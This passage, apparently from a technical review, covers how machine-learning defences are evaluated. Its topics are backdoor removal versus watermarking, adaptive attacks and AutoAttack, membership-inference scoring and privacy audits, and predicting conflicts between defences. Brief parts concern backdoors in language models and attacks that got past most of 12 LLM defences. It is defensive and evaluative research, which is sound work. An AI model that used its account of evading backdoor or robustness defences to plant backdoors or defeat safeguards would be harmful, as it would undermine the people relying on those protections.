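| Watermark through the training objective | Watermark accuracy | 6.3% | 85.6% ± 2.5 | 62.2% | 93.7% ± 11.0 |
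| Group fairness penalty | Gap in equalised odds | not tested | not tested | 28.1 points | 10.9 points ± 2.8 |

On faces, the watermarked model scored 93.7%, but a model without the watermark already scored 62.2%, so the watermark added only about 31 points. Fine-tuning reliably removed the backdoor on the clothing images. On the faces, the large standard deviation suggests that the backdoor survived in some runs and almost disappeared in others, so a developer who trained only one model could have reported either result.

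Pruning seems better than fine-tuning on the faces, but it also cut accuracy there by about 15 points. Researchers often leave out accuracy, but a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a defence works, because a model that picks one of ten labels at random also has one. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Attack success rates were available for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but accuracy on clean data was available for only about 48% and 39%.

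Most of the papers also do not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor. The company needs to know this because it cannot tell in advance whether anyone has poisoned its classifier.

### Where the tests overlap

The attack success rate for a backdoor and the accuracy of a backdoor watermark have the same formula:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ with the patch) = t]

Here N is the number of test images, f is the classifier, t is the label chosen for images with the patch, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Duddu and colleagues used the same white five-by-five-pixel patch on 10% of the training images for both the backdoor and the watermark. A developer removing backdoors wants a score of 0%, while an owner checking a watermark wants 100%.

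In practice, the lowest score on the clothing images is about 10%, because a tenth of the test images show the chosen kind of clothing anyway. The 9.9% score after fine-tuning therefore means the backdoor was gone. Fine-tuning would probably remove an owner's watermark of this kind just as thoroughly.

Other measurements also have more than one use:

| Measurement | Used to test protection | Used to prove theft or misuse |
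|---|---|---|
| How often a patch produces the chosen label | Backdoor defences | Model watermarks planted through the data |
| How differently a model treats its training records and other records | Membership inference tests, privacy audits | Some data watermarks, dataset inference |
| Which small changes to an input alter the answer | Robustness tests | Fingerprints, and the distances in dataset inference |

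The methods in the second row can replace one another. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares ways to detect a single planted record after one training run of a language model. The most effective was a watermark made of random noise, followed by a secret token.

However, accusing another developer requires stronger evidence than testing one's own model does. If the company accuses a rival of training on its photographs, it has to know how often the test would wrongly flag a model that was not trained on them. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), nobody can estimate this rate for a large production model, because outsiders do not know its training data or how the developer sampled it.

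Random canaries, which are records planted for a test, avoid the problem. A publisher could generate 1,000 equally plausible canaries, pick one at random and publish only that one. A model that was not trained on the published canary would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a lower loss on it than on the other 999. Watermarked data and the extraction of whole records can also support a claim that a model was trained on particular data.

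A robust model should classify adversarial examples correctly, whereas the owner of a fingerprinted model hopes that copies will make the same mistakes on them as the original. Dataset inference combines adversarial examples with a membership test. Duddu and colleagues used three kinds of adversarial change to measure how far records lie from the decision boundary, then accepted a theft claim if the p-value was below 0.05. Even if the test's assumptions hold, that threshold allows an average of up to one false accusation for every 20 innocent models tested.

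### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence can pass a test because it is strong or because the attack was unsuitable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no limits except the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack.

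The usual checklist for robustness tests dates from 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it recommends adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged, meaning that more computation would not make it stronger.

Testers should combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are common to both. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 60 images, so the correct figure is 40%.

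Even researchers who try to adapt their attacks to a defence often do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the designers had attempted adaptive tests. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences for language models with attacks designed for each one, and got past most of them. About 58% of the backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, but this figure doesn't measure how good those attacks were.

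### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed a simpler cause of failed tests, which is that testers choose poor settings for their attacks. Their AutoAttack has no settings to choose. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best image it has found.
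- A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and tries to push the image towards each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack ignores gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

The different loss matters because the usual one can hide a model's weaknesses. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 10, 4 and 2. If it multiplied every score by 100, it would make the same decisions, but its probability for the top label would differ from 1 by only about e^−600. A computer rounds that difference to zero, so the gradient vanishes and the search has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's loss is

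−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_y is the score of the correct label, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −6/8 = −0.75 for both versions of the network. The formula needs at least three labels, so Duddu and colleagues could not use it on their two-label face classifier.

Croce and Hein retested 49 models whose predictions involve no randomness. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original researchers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, TRADES, and three defences published in 2020 by Zhang and Xu, Xiao and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues. For Pang and colleagues, it shows the more accurate of their two models.

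| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
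| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Auto-PGD with the usual loss made Pang and colleagues' model look 89.5% robust, but with the new loss it found an adversarial example for every image. FAB failed completely on Xiao and colleagues' model, which has a clean accuracy of 79.3%, but Square Attack did well. A company that used only one of these attacks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either defence.

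For models that use randomness, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, because a single gradient may point the search in the wrong direction. In seven of nine cases, they found robustness more than ten points lower than originally reported.

AutoAttack remains a harder test than a simple search. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model had a robust accuracy of 51.3% under a 50-step search and 42.4% under AutoAttack. The closest competing model scored 41.7% under AutoAttack, but with only three seeds and standard deviations of about half a point, the ranking of the two is uncertain.

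Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test. It uses no knowledge of the particular defence, so an attacker who has that knowledge may succeed more often. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

AutoAttack is also a poor way to compare models that have had no robustness training, since nearly all of them fell below 10% accuracy under it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). The paper cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

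Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 of their targets. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this claim directly by giving a language model a defence's paper, its code and 1,000 images and asking it to break the defence. The baseline is the defences' average accuracy under an attack that does nothing, 85.8%. For the company, an automated attacker would be a cheap addition to AutoAttack, but a skilled person might still break a defence that it could not.

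### Scoring privacy attacks by their confident guesses

In a membership inference test, an attacker receives records that the model trained on and an equal number that it did not, and guesses which are which. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows why the obvious score, the share of correct guesses, is misleading.

Suppose one attacker identifies 0.1% of customers with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Another attacker is right 50.05% of the time about each customer. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first has exposed anyone.

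A real attack had the same problem. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Its accuracy on a CIFAR-10 classifier was 60% overall, but Carlini and colleagues found that it was only 48% on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be surest. Many images have a low loss simply because they are easy to classify. The attack could reliably identify only images that were not in the training data.

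Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the attacker's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. The loss attack has a true positive rate of 0% when the false positive rate is held at 0.1%.

Their own attack, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), takes account of how easy each record is:

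1. Train many shadow models on random parts of a similar dataset, so that some include the target photograph and others do not.
2. Record how well each shadow model fits the photograph. Fit one bell curve to the results from models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. Query the real model and calculate how much likelier its answer is under the first curve than under the second.
4. Name the photograph as a member only if this ratio exceeds a high threshold.

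At low false positive rates, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks.

### Turning an attack into a privacy audit

Suppose a tester has 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and an attacker identifies 101 of them as members, 100 correctly. The attacker is also right about the 9,999 non-members they did not name, so their accuracy is 10,099 out of 20,000, or 50.5%, which looks harmless.

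However, the true positive rate is 1% and the false positive rate is 0.01%, so the attacker is 100 times as likely to name a member as a non-member. Differential privacy limits this ratio. Its definition covers every possible set of results, including the set of models that would lead the attacker to say "member", so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

*UniAud* (2025) gives the bound ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR) when δ is negligible. With a ratio of 100, the bound is about 4.6, so a training method that guarantees ε = 1 should almost never produce such a result. A privacy audit uses this reasoning to find a lower limit on ε.

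The estimate of 4.6 is weak because the false positive rate is based on a single mistake. With two mistakes, the estimate would fall to ln(50), or 3.9, and with none it would be infinite. Because of sampling error, the true positive rate could be as low as 0.81% and the false positive rate as high as 0.056%, so the company could say with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 2.7.

This figure also assumes that the guesses are independent, that the tester fixed the threshold in advance, and that the member records were chosen at random. Independence is doubtful for 20,000 guesses about one model, because the same parameters influence every answer.

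An audit can reveal software mistakes. If the company believes it trained with ε = 1 but forgot to replace batch normalisation, the audit may give a lower limit for ε well above 1.

The most rigorous method is to train many models on two datasets that differ in one record and compare the results. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that this method can get arbitrarily close to the true ε with enough training runs. Few companies can afford it for a large model. In a cheaper method, the tester randomly includes or leaves out each of many canaries in a single training run, then guesses which ones are present. This gives valid lower bounds on ε, but experiments suggest that they can stay below the true value however much data the tester collects.

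Researchers have been improving one-run auditing. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a stronger attack raises the lower limit on privacy loss in tests on CIFAR-10. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) also raised the limit by using the full strength of each canary's signal instead of reducing it to a yes or no. Their method needs access to the internals of training.

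Audits have mostly undermined the hope that DP-SGD leaks far less than its proof allows. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that audits can find lower limits on ε within about 30% of the proved value under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. The first such results assumed an attacker who can choose the gradient that a record contributes. An attacker like the insurer, who sees only the finished classifier's answers, will probably learn less.

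### Why many privacy evaluations were misleading

Many defences against membership inference offer no privacy guarantee, but their designers claim that they reduce accuracy less than DP-SGD does. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five of these defences and found three faults in earlier evaluations. Testers had averaged results over all records, used weak attacks, and compared the defences with poor versions of DP-SGD.

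To show the problem with averages, they imagine a method that reveals whether one particular person's record is in the dataset and nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but the method looks almost perfectly private in a test that averages over 50,000 records, and adding more records makes it look even better.

Real models behave similarly, though less extremely. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

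Nobody can train 20,000 models for every test, so Aerni and colleagues propose a cheaper one:

1. Choose 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed records, such as images with random wrong labels.
2. Train 64 models, and include each canary in exactly half of them.
3. Treat each model in turn as the target and the other 63 as shadow models, and attack only the canaries.
4. Pool the 32,000 guesses. Half concern non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false accusations.

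The choice of canaries strongly affects the result. The attack found the 500 most exposed real images only 63% of the time on average, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. It would find randomly chosen images about 4% of the time.

The best canaries and attacks also depend on the defence. HAMP hides a model's confidence, so the usual attack found only 2.1% of members, but an attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. DFKD, which trains the released model only on synthetic images, looked like one of the most private defences in the averaged test, but the attack found 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries.

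SELENA trains several teacher models on parts of the data, then trains a student on each image using only the teachers that were not trained on that image. However, these teachers may have been trained on a near-duplicate with a wrong label, which they then pass on to the student. When Aerni and colleagues added such duplicates, the share of canaries that the attack found rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.

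They then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored its formal guarantee. One version reached 91% accuracy with an ε above 10⁸, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Even so, every defence of similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many canaries. A version with 88% accuracy exposed a tenth as many canaries as HAMP, the best of the five defences.

The comparison may make DP-SGD look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had no attack designed specifically for it and used LiRA. The experiments were also limited to CIFAR-10. Still, before adopting any cheaper privacy defence, the company should compare it with DP-SGD at the same accuracy.

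### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept the focus on exposed records. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that outliers are vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same set-up of 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models to compare an undefended model, one of the five defences, and DP-SGD. Attacks have also improved, so older results probably understate the leak. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports true positive rates more than 25% higher than those of strong earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

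Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found two errors that can make leakage look worse than it is. One arises when testers draw all their shadow models' training sets from the same limited pool of data. This makes the models too similar, so the two bell curves in LiRA are too narrow. If each training set contains half the pool, the variance is about half what it should be.

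Suppose the centres of the curves are really 0.5 apart, measured in units of their combined spread. The attacker then ranks a random member above a random non-member 69% of the time. If the measured variance is half the true variance, the distance appears to be 0.71 and the attacker's success rate appears to be 76%. Testers can correct this by dividing the measured variance by 1 − N/N₊, where N is the size of each training set and N₊ is the size of the pool. This can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from the training algorithm and not from the choice of data.

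The other error comes from using one threshold for all records. When the overall false positive rate is 1%, the rate may be much higher for some photographs and almost zero for others. This variation can change which defence appears more private. Jälkö and colleagues suggest rescaling each record's scores by the average and standard deviation of its scores from models that did not train on it. With 64 shadow models, the corrected results were close to those from 4,096.

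These methods still take a lot of computation for models of text and other sequences. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), testers would often have to train too many models to get a reasonable estimate at a low false positive rate.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that membership inference attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. It warns that developers who rely on these attacks as tests may overestimate the risk and give up accuracy for protection they do not need.

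The two positions are partly compatible, because a test on mislabelled canaries estimates the worst case and gives little information about what a typical insurer could do. The worst case matters more than usual for the company, since a patient with a rare skin condition may be the kind of outlier that a classifier memorises. Jälkö and colleagues cite Knolle and colleagues' 2026 study of medical AI, which found that some individuals are far more exposed than average.

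### How mature the tests are

The families differ in how much a developer can conclude from a good score.

| Family | Usual score | Formal guarantee | Shared test | Agreed pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion robustness | Robust accuracy | Only for certified methods, within a small radius | AutoAttack and RobustBench | None, though researchers agree on limits for the change |
| Poisoning defences | Attack success rate | Rare, and limited to average loss | Several testbeds | None |
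| Differential privacy | ε and δ | Yes | Audits | Loose guidance from NIST |
| Privacy defences without a guarantee | True positive rate at a low false positive rate | None | Canary tests | None |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Share of matches, or a p-value | Rare | No equivalent of AutoAttack | Varies by scheme |
| Group fairness | Gap between groups | Not usually | Benchmarks with common code | None |
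| Explanations | Explanation error | None | None | None |

Evasion robustness has the best shared test, and differential privacy has the strongest guarantee. Neither provides a score the company can use to establish that a model is safe enough. Researchers who test for membership inference do not agree on which false positive rate to use. Aerni and colleagues use 0.1%, while Waheed and colleagues use 1% in their library.

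Backdoor researchers have several public testbeds, including TrojAI, BackdoorBench and, for language models, BackdoorLLM. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), these testbeds hardly change after release, so a defence may work only against old attacks. Abad and colleagues report that more than 73% of defences are tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, while only about 20% are tested on ImageNet.

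In a retest of representative defences across about 2,800 successful experiments, only one, Metasift, worked well on ImageNet. It kept the attack success rate at 1% or less and accuracy at roughly 66 to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it stopped a subtler attack only by reducing accuracy to single digits. Another defence failed against BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, which succeeded 93.8% of the time. A defence that stops difficult attacks may therefore still fail against easy ones.

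Fairness tests need no attacker, but researchers have to choose a definition of fairness. Sharma and colleagues use demographic parity, while Duddu and colleagues use equalised odds, so their results are not comparable. If a skin condition affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, a classifier that is always right has no gap in equalised odds but a gap of ten percentage points in demographic parity. Equalised odds is the more sensible choice for a diagnosis.

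Explanations have the weakest tests. Duddu and colleagues measured the error of their explanations relative to a blank image and got 0.12 for clothing and 0.59 for faces. They had no undefended baseline, so they had to assume the explanations worked. Defences for language models are also hard to compare because the field changes quickly and lacks established baselines, as Waheed and colleagues note.

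Where no pass mark exists, the company should set one before it sees any results. For example, it could accept a backdoor defence only if the attack success rate is within five points of a clean model's in all five runs and accuracy falls by less than two points. It should also set a separate accuracy limit for dark skin.

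## Predicting which defences will conflict

Adversarial training, DP-SGD and a watermark may each pass their own tests but interfere with one another in the same classifier. Testing every combination takes a long time. Eleven defences make 55 pairs, 165 sets of three and 330 sets of four, and each test may require training a model five times. Researchers have therefore tried to predict conflicts from how each defence works.

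### Ownership checks with adversarial training and DP-SGD

Much of the later work relies on experiments in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022). They tested three ownership checks: a backdoor watermark of 100 unrelated images, radioactive data on 10% of the training images, and dataset inference. They combined each with adversarial training and, separately, with DP-SGD at ε = 3, and trained ten models per pair on each of three image datasets.

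A pair of defences counted as conflicting if accuracy or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points, watermark accuracy fell by more than 30 points, or the evidence of ownership became too weak. For radioactive data, that evidence is the difference in loss between unmarked and marked images, which had to stay above 0.01.

| Measurement | Defences | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
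| Watermark accuracy | Watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Watermark accuracy | With DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Watermark accuracy | With adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy | Adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy | With the watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Loss difference | Radioactive data alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Loss difference | With DP-SGD | 0.091 | 0.110 | 0.190 |
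| Loss difference | With adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

DP-SGD destroyed the watermark because the trigger images have arbitrary labels that the network must memorise one by one. Radioactive data survived DP-SGD, probably because many marked images push the network in the same direction. The CIFAR-10 figures for DP-SGD are less informative because those models were only 35 to 38% accurate.

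Adversarial training left the watermark intact but provided much less robustness. Szyller and Asokan had expected the watermark to suffer. They suggest that the network represents the trigger images much like ordinary ones, so the arbitrary labels make it easier to find a small change that causes an error. Adversarial training did erase radioactive data, which marks images with faint changes similar to adversarial ones. This could matter to the skin-condition company even if it never marks its own data. If it bought photographs marked this way, adversarial training would remove the supplier's evidence.

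Dataset inference worked in every combination, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰, but it wrongly flagged independent models as copies, as it had in the tests by Liu and colleagues. When Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a model on each, the test flagged one model as a copy of the other with a p-value of about 10⁻¹². It may have worked in every combination partly because it responds to any model trained on similar data.

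The researchers then tried to remove the conflicts. Loosening ε never raised watermark accuracy above 50%. Applying DP-SGD only to the ordinary images and training normally on the trigger images raised it to 97%, 99% and 67% on the three datasets. They question whether such a model is still differentially private. But the steps on the trigger images use only those images and the current parameters, so the guarantee for customers should hold as long as the trigger images contain no customer data. The same separation hardly helped adversarial training, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 65% to 69%.

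### Overfitting and memorisation

In their 2023 systematisation, Duddu and colleagues proposed a general explanation for why a defence against one risk can raise or lower another. A defence changes how much a model overfits or memorises its training data, or relies on the model doing so, and many attacks exploit overfitting and memorisation.

Overfitting is a property of the whole model, while memorisation concerns a single record. For record i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, they define memorisation as

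mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is in the training data] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when it is not]

If models trained on an unusual photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 20% of the time, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75.

Duddu and colleagues list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as dataset size, the number of rare records, model size and the distance of records from the decision boundary. To predict a side effect, a developer looks for a factor linked to both the defence and the risk. The defence should raise the risk if the factor moves in the same direction with both, and lower it if the factor moves in opposite directions.

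They tested two predictions about pairs that nobody had studied, using census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

The first prediction was that group fairness makes data reconstruction harder. Reconstruction works better when a model treats groups differently, and fairness training reduces that difference. As predicted, with ten attributes per person, fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. The benefit was also predicted to disappear with more attributes, which make reconstruction hard anyway. With 20 attributes, the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training. Fairness training also cut the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%, which may have contributed to making its answers less useful to the attacker.

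The second prediction was that explanations leak facts about the dataset. An attacker saw only a model's explanations and tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of its training data. With 15 attributes, the attacker was right 65 to 81% of the time, depending on the explanation method. With 35 attributes, this fell to between 50 and 60%. Larger models leaked more. But the experiment compared the attacker with random guessing, and customers also see predictions, which leak information too, so it doesn't show how much explanations add to the leak.

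A more basic weakness is that the account's factors often give conflicting predictions. In the researchers' tables, six factors link adversarial training with membership inference. Four suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk, and two suggest that it raises it. Experiments have found that the risk rises. The method gives the right answer here only if an expert decides that the most important factor is how differently the model behaves on training records and other records. For some pairs, the tables have too few common factors to give any answer.

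Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows correlation, not causation, and that they chose their two test cases from a list of 14 unexplored pairs because those were easy to implement. Waheed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors was still missing.

Later results for language models suggest that a family of defences may be too broad a category for predicting conflicts. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) measured how 18 deployed defences changed risks they did not target. Of 97 comparisons, 42 showed a significant increase in another risk and 37 a significant decrease. On the same model, one safety defence lowered a measure of privacy leakage by 33.5%, while another more than doubled it.

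### The different-stages rule

A company that wants to combine two defences needs to know whether one will weaken the other. The simplest rule is that defences are compatible if and only if they act at different pipeline stages. The reasoning is that a defence that changes the data and one that changes the training modify different parts of the pipeline.

The pipeline stage at which defences act does not reliably predict whether they will conflict. DP-SGD acts during training, yet it destroys a backdoor watermark added before training. Defences at the same stage can also be compatible. Duddu and colleagues added a dataset watermark and a model watermark to the same training images, and both remained detectable in at least 99.9% of cases.

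They identify two causes of conflict that the rule does not cover. A later defence may repair a weakness that an earlier one depends on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes.

### Def\Con's four questions

Duddu and colleagues developed a method, Def\Con, based on these causes. It takes two defences in the order a developer would apply them.

1. Do they act in the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
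2. What does the later defence change? If it changes the whole model or every training record, predict a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the earlier defence. If it changes only a few records or answers, or nothing, predict that the two are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a risk? A backdoor watermark does, because it works only if the model can learn a backdoor. If the earlier defence relies on no risk, predict that the two are compatible.
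4. Does the later defence reduce that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

The paper's formal appendix states question 2 differently, so that two defences in the same stage conflict only if both make global changes. The version above is more sensible. If a company marks a few photographs and then replaces the whole dataset with synthetic images, the marks will probably disappear, even though the marking was only a local change.

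Suppose the skin-condition company wants a backdoor watermark, adversarial training, DP-SGD and dataset inference as a fingerprint. Answering the questions for each pair of defences takes a few minutes.

| Earlier defence | Later defence | Reason | Prediction | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Adversarial training | The watermark needs a backdoor, which adversarial training is assumed to weaken | Conflict | Conflict |
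| Watermark | DP-SGD | The watermark needs a backdoor, which DP-SGD weakens | Conflict | Conflict |
| Watermark | Fingerprint | Fingerprinting does not remove backdoors | Compatible | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | DP-SGD | Both act during training and change the whole model | Conflict | Not tested by Duddu and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | Fingerprint | Adversarial training relies on no risk | Compatible | Compatible |
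| DP-SGD | Fingerprint | DP-SGD relies on no risk | Compatible | Compatible |

Based on these answers, the company would give up the watermark, keep the fingerprint, and either choose between adversarial training and DP-SGD or look for a way to train with both at once.

Duddu and colleagues correctly predict that the watermark and adversarial training will conflict, but their reason is doubtful. They assume that adversarial training suppresses the backdoor that serves as the watermark, whereas in Szyller and Asokan's experiments the watermark survived and robustness fell. A company that relied on that reason would check the watermark, find it intact and miss the damage to its protection against retouched photographs.

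Questions 3 and 4 also check only whether the earlier defence relies on a risk, not whether the later one does. Conferrable examples, the fingerprints made from altered images, need a model that such images can fool. Duddu and colleagues cite a finding that these fingerprints stop working after adversarial training. Def\Con predicts no conflict because here the later defence relies on the risk. Asking the questions in both directions would catch this case, but it might wrongly predict a conflict between DP-SGD and dataset inference, which exploits differences between training records and other records.

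### How accurate the predictions were

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with the different-stages rule on eight pairs of defences from earlier research and 30 pairs they tested themselves. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs predicted correctly and the share of conflicts predicted correctly.

| Test | Compatible pairs | Conflicts | Def\Con | Different-stages rule |
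|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known pairs | 5 | 3 | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new pairs, standard settings | 22 | 8 | 81% | 36% |
| 30 new pairs, after tuning | 23 | 7 | 86% | 36% (as reported) |

The different-stages rule is a weak baseline because it found none of the conflicts in any of these tests. Answering "compatible" every time would score 50%, which is higher than the rule's score.

The score on known pairs is not an independent test, because the researchers had refined Def\Con on this earlier work. Six of the eight pairs come from Szyller and Asokan. One correct prediction also depends on the researchers' judgement that a pair of privacy and fairness defences, both acting before training, makes local changes. Elsewhere in the paper, they give synthetic data for privacy or fairness as an example of a global change. If they had labelled this pair's changes global, Def\Con would have wrongly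 predicted a conflict and scored 80%.

The 30 new pairs are a better test. Duddu and colleagues made their predictions before training the clothing and face classifiers with each pair. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence did worse than it had alone on either dataset. Def\Con correctly predicted the result for 27 pairs, including all 22 compatible ones.

It found five of the eight conflicts, all between a backdoor watermark and a defence that removes backdoors. In three of them, the attack success rate and the watermark accuracy were almost the same measurement, so no outcome could have satisfied both defences. After fine-tuning on the clothing images, for example, both figures were 10.18%. A developer could predict these conflicts without Def\Con.

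The three conflicts that it missed were less obvious:

- Pruning after adversarial training removed much of the robustness. On the clothing images, robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0%, and on the faces from 37.4% to zero. Clean accuracy rose to about the level of an undefended model, which suggests that pruning had largely undone the adversarial training. The researchers think that the parameters that store adversarial examples overlap with those that store poisons.
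- Dataset inference stopped working on the face classifier after fairness training, with an average p-value of 0.68. Fairness training may have moved the decision boundary on which the test relies.
- A dataset watermark weakened DAWN, the watermark that alters a few answers. On the faces, DAWN's watermark accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

Duddu and colleagues also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining two such defences means changing the training procedure and they wanted to test defences as published. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten, including adversarial training with DP-SGD and DP-SGD with a fairness penalty, two pairs that a company with medical data is particularly likely to want.

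The models were a two-layer network for clothing and a standard image network for faces. On census records, only four of the 11 defences could be used, which left two valid pairs, and both behaved as predicted.

Conflicts are harder to predict in language models. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of defences, one after the other, to six models with about one to eight billion parameters each. The six defences covered safety, privacy and fairness, and all of them change the parameters of a finished model. By Question 2, all 144 combinations should therefore conflict, but the paper found conflicts in only 57. It counted a conflict when the later defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the earlier protection.

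The outcome also depended on the model. In one combination, the first defence trained the model to prefer safe answers and the second made it forget selected data. The second defence undid 70% of the first one's safety gain on a Gemma model with two billion parameters, but made a Gemma model with seven billion even safer. Def\Con takes no information about the model, so it gives the same prediction for both. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance, and their counts do not show how often a combination would conflict if the training were repeated.

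### Tuning and combinations of three

A conflict found under standard settings may disappear under others, so Duddu and colleagues used different settings to retest all eight conflicts among the new pairs. Six persisted on both datasets. Another, between a dataset watermark and pruning, disappeared on the clothing images but not on the faces.

Only the conflict between the dataset watermark and DAWN counted as solved, which raised Def\Con's score from 81% to 86%. The one setting of 18 that worked used a smaller trigger, marked 30% of the training images instead of 10%, and altered 2% of the service's answers instead of 0.2%. For the skin-condition company, that would mean ten times as many deliberately wrong diagnoses. Even then, DAWN's watermark accuracy was 70%, which the researchers accepted as similar to the original 78% because results varied so much between runs.

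A developer can predict conflicts among three or more defences by checking them in pairs and trying different orders for those in the same stage. This assumes that three defences are compatible whenever every pair is. Duddu and colleagues tested six sets of three, built from pairs that had already worked, and report that such combinations can be effective. One set combined a dataset watermark, fairness training and DAWN on the face classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 79.2%, the dataset watermark was always detectable, and DAWN's watermark accuracy was 73%.

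The other results are less clear. In a set with adversarial training, explanations and DAWN, the explanation error on clothing was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone. The clothing results for a set with pruning match those for a set with fine-tuning to the last digit, probably because of a copying error. None of the six sets includes DP-SGD. The researchers present the sets as illustrations, and the results can't show how often the pairwise method would be wrong.

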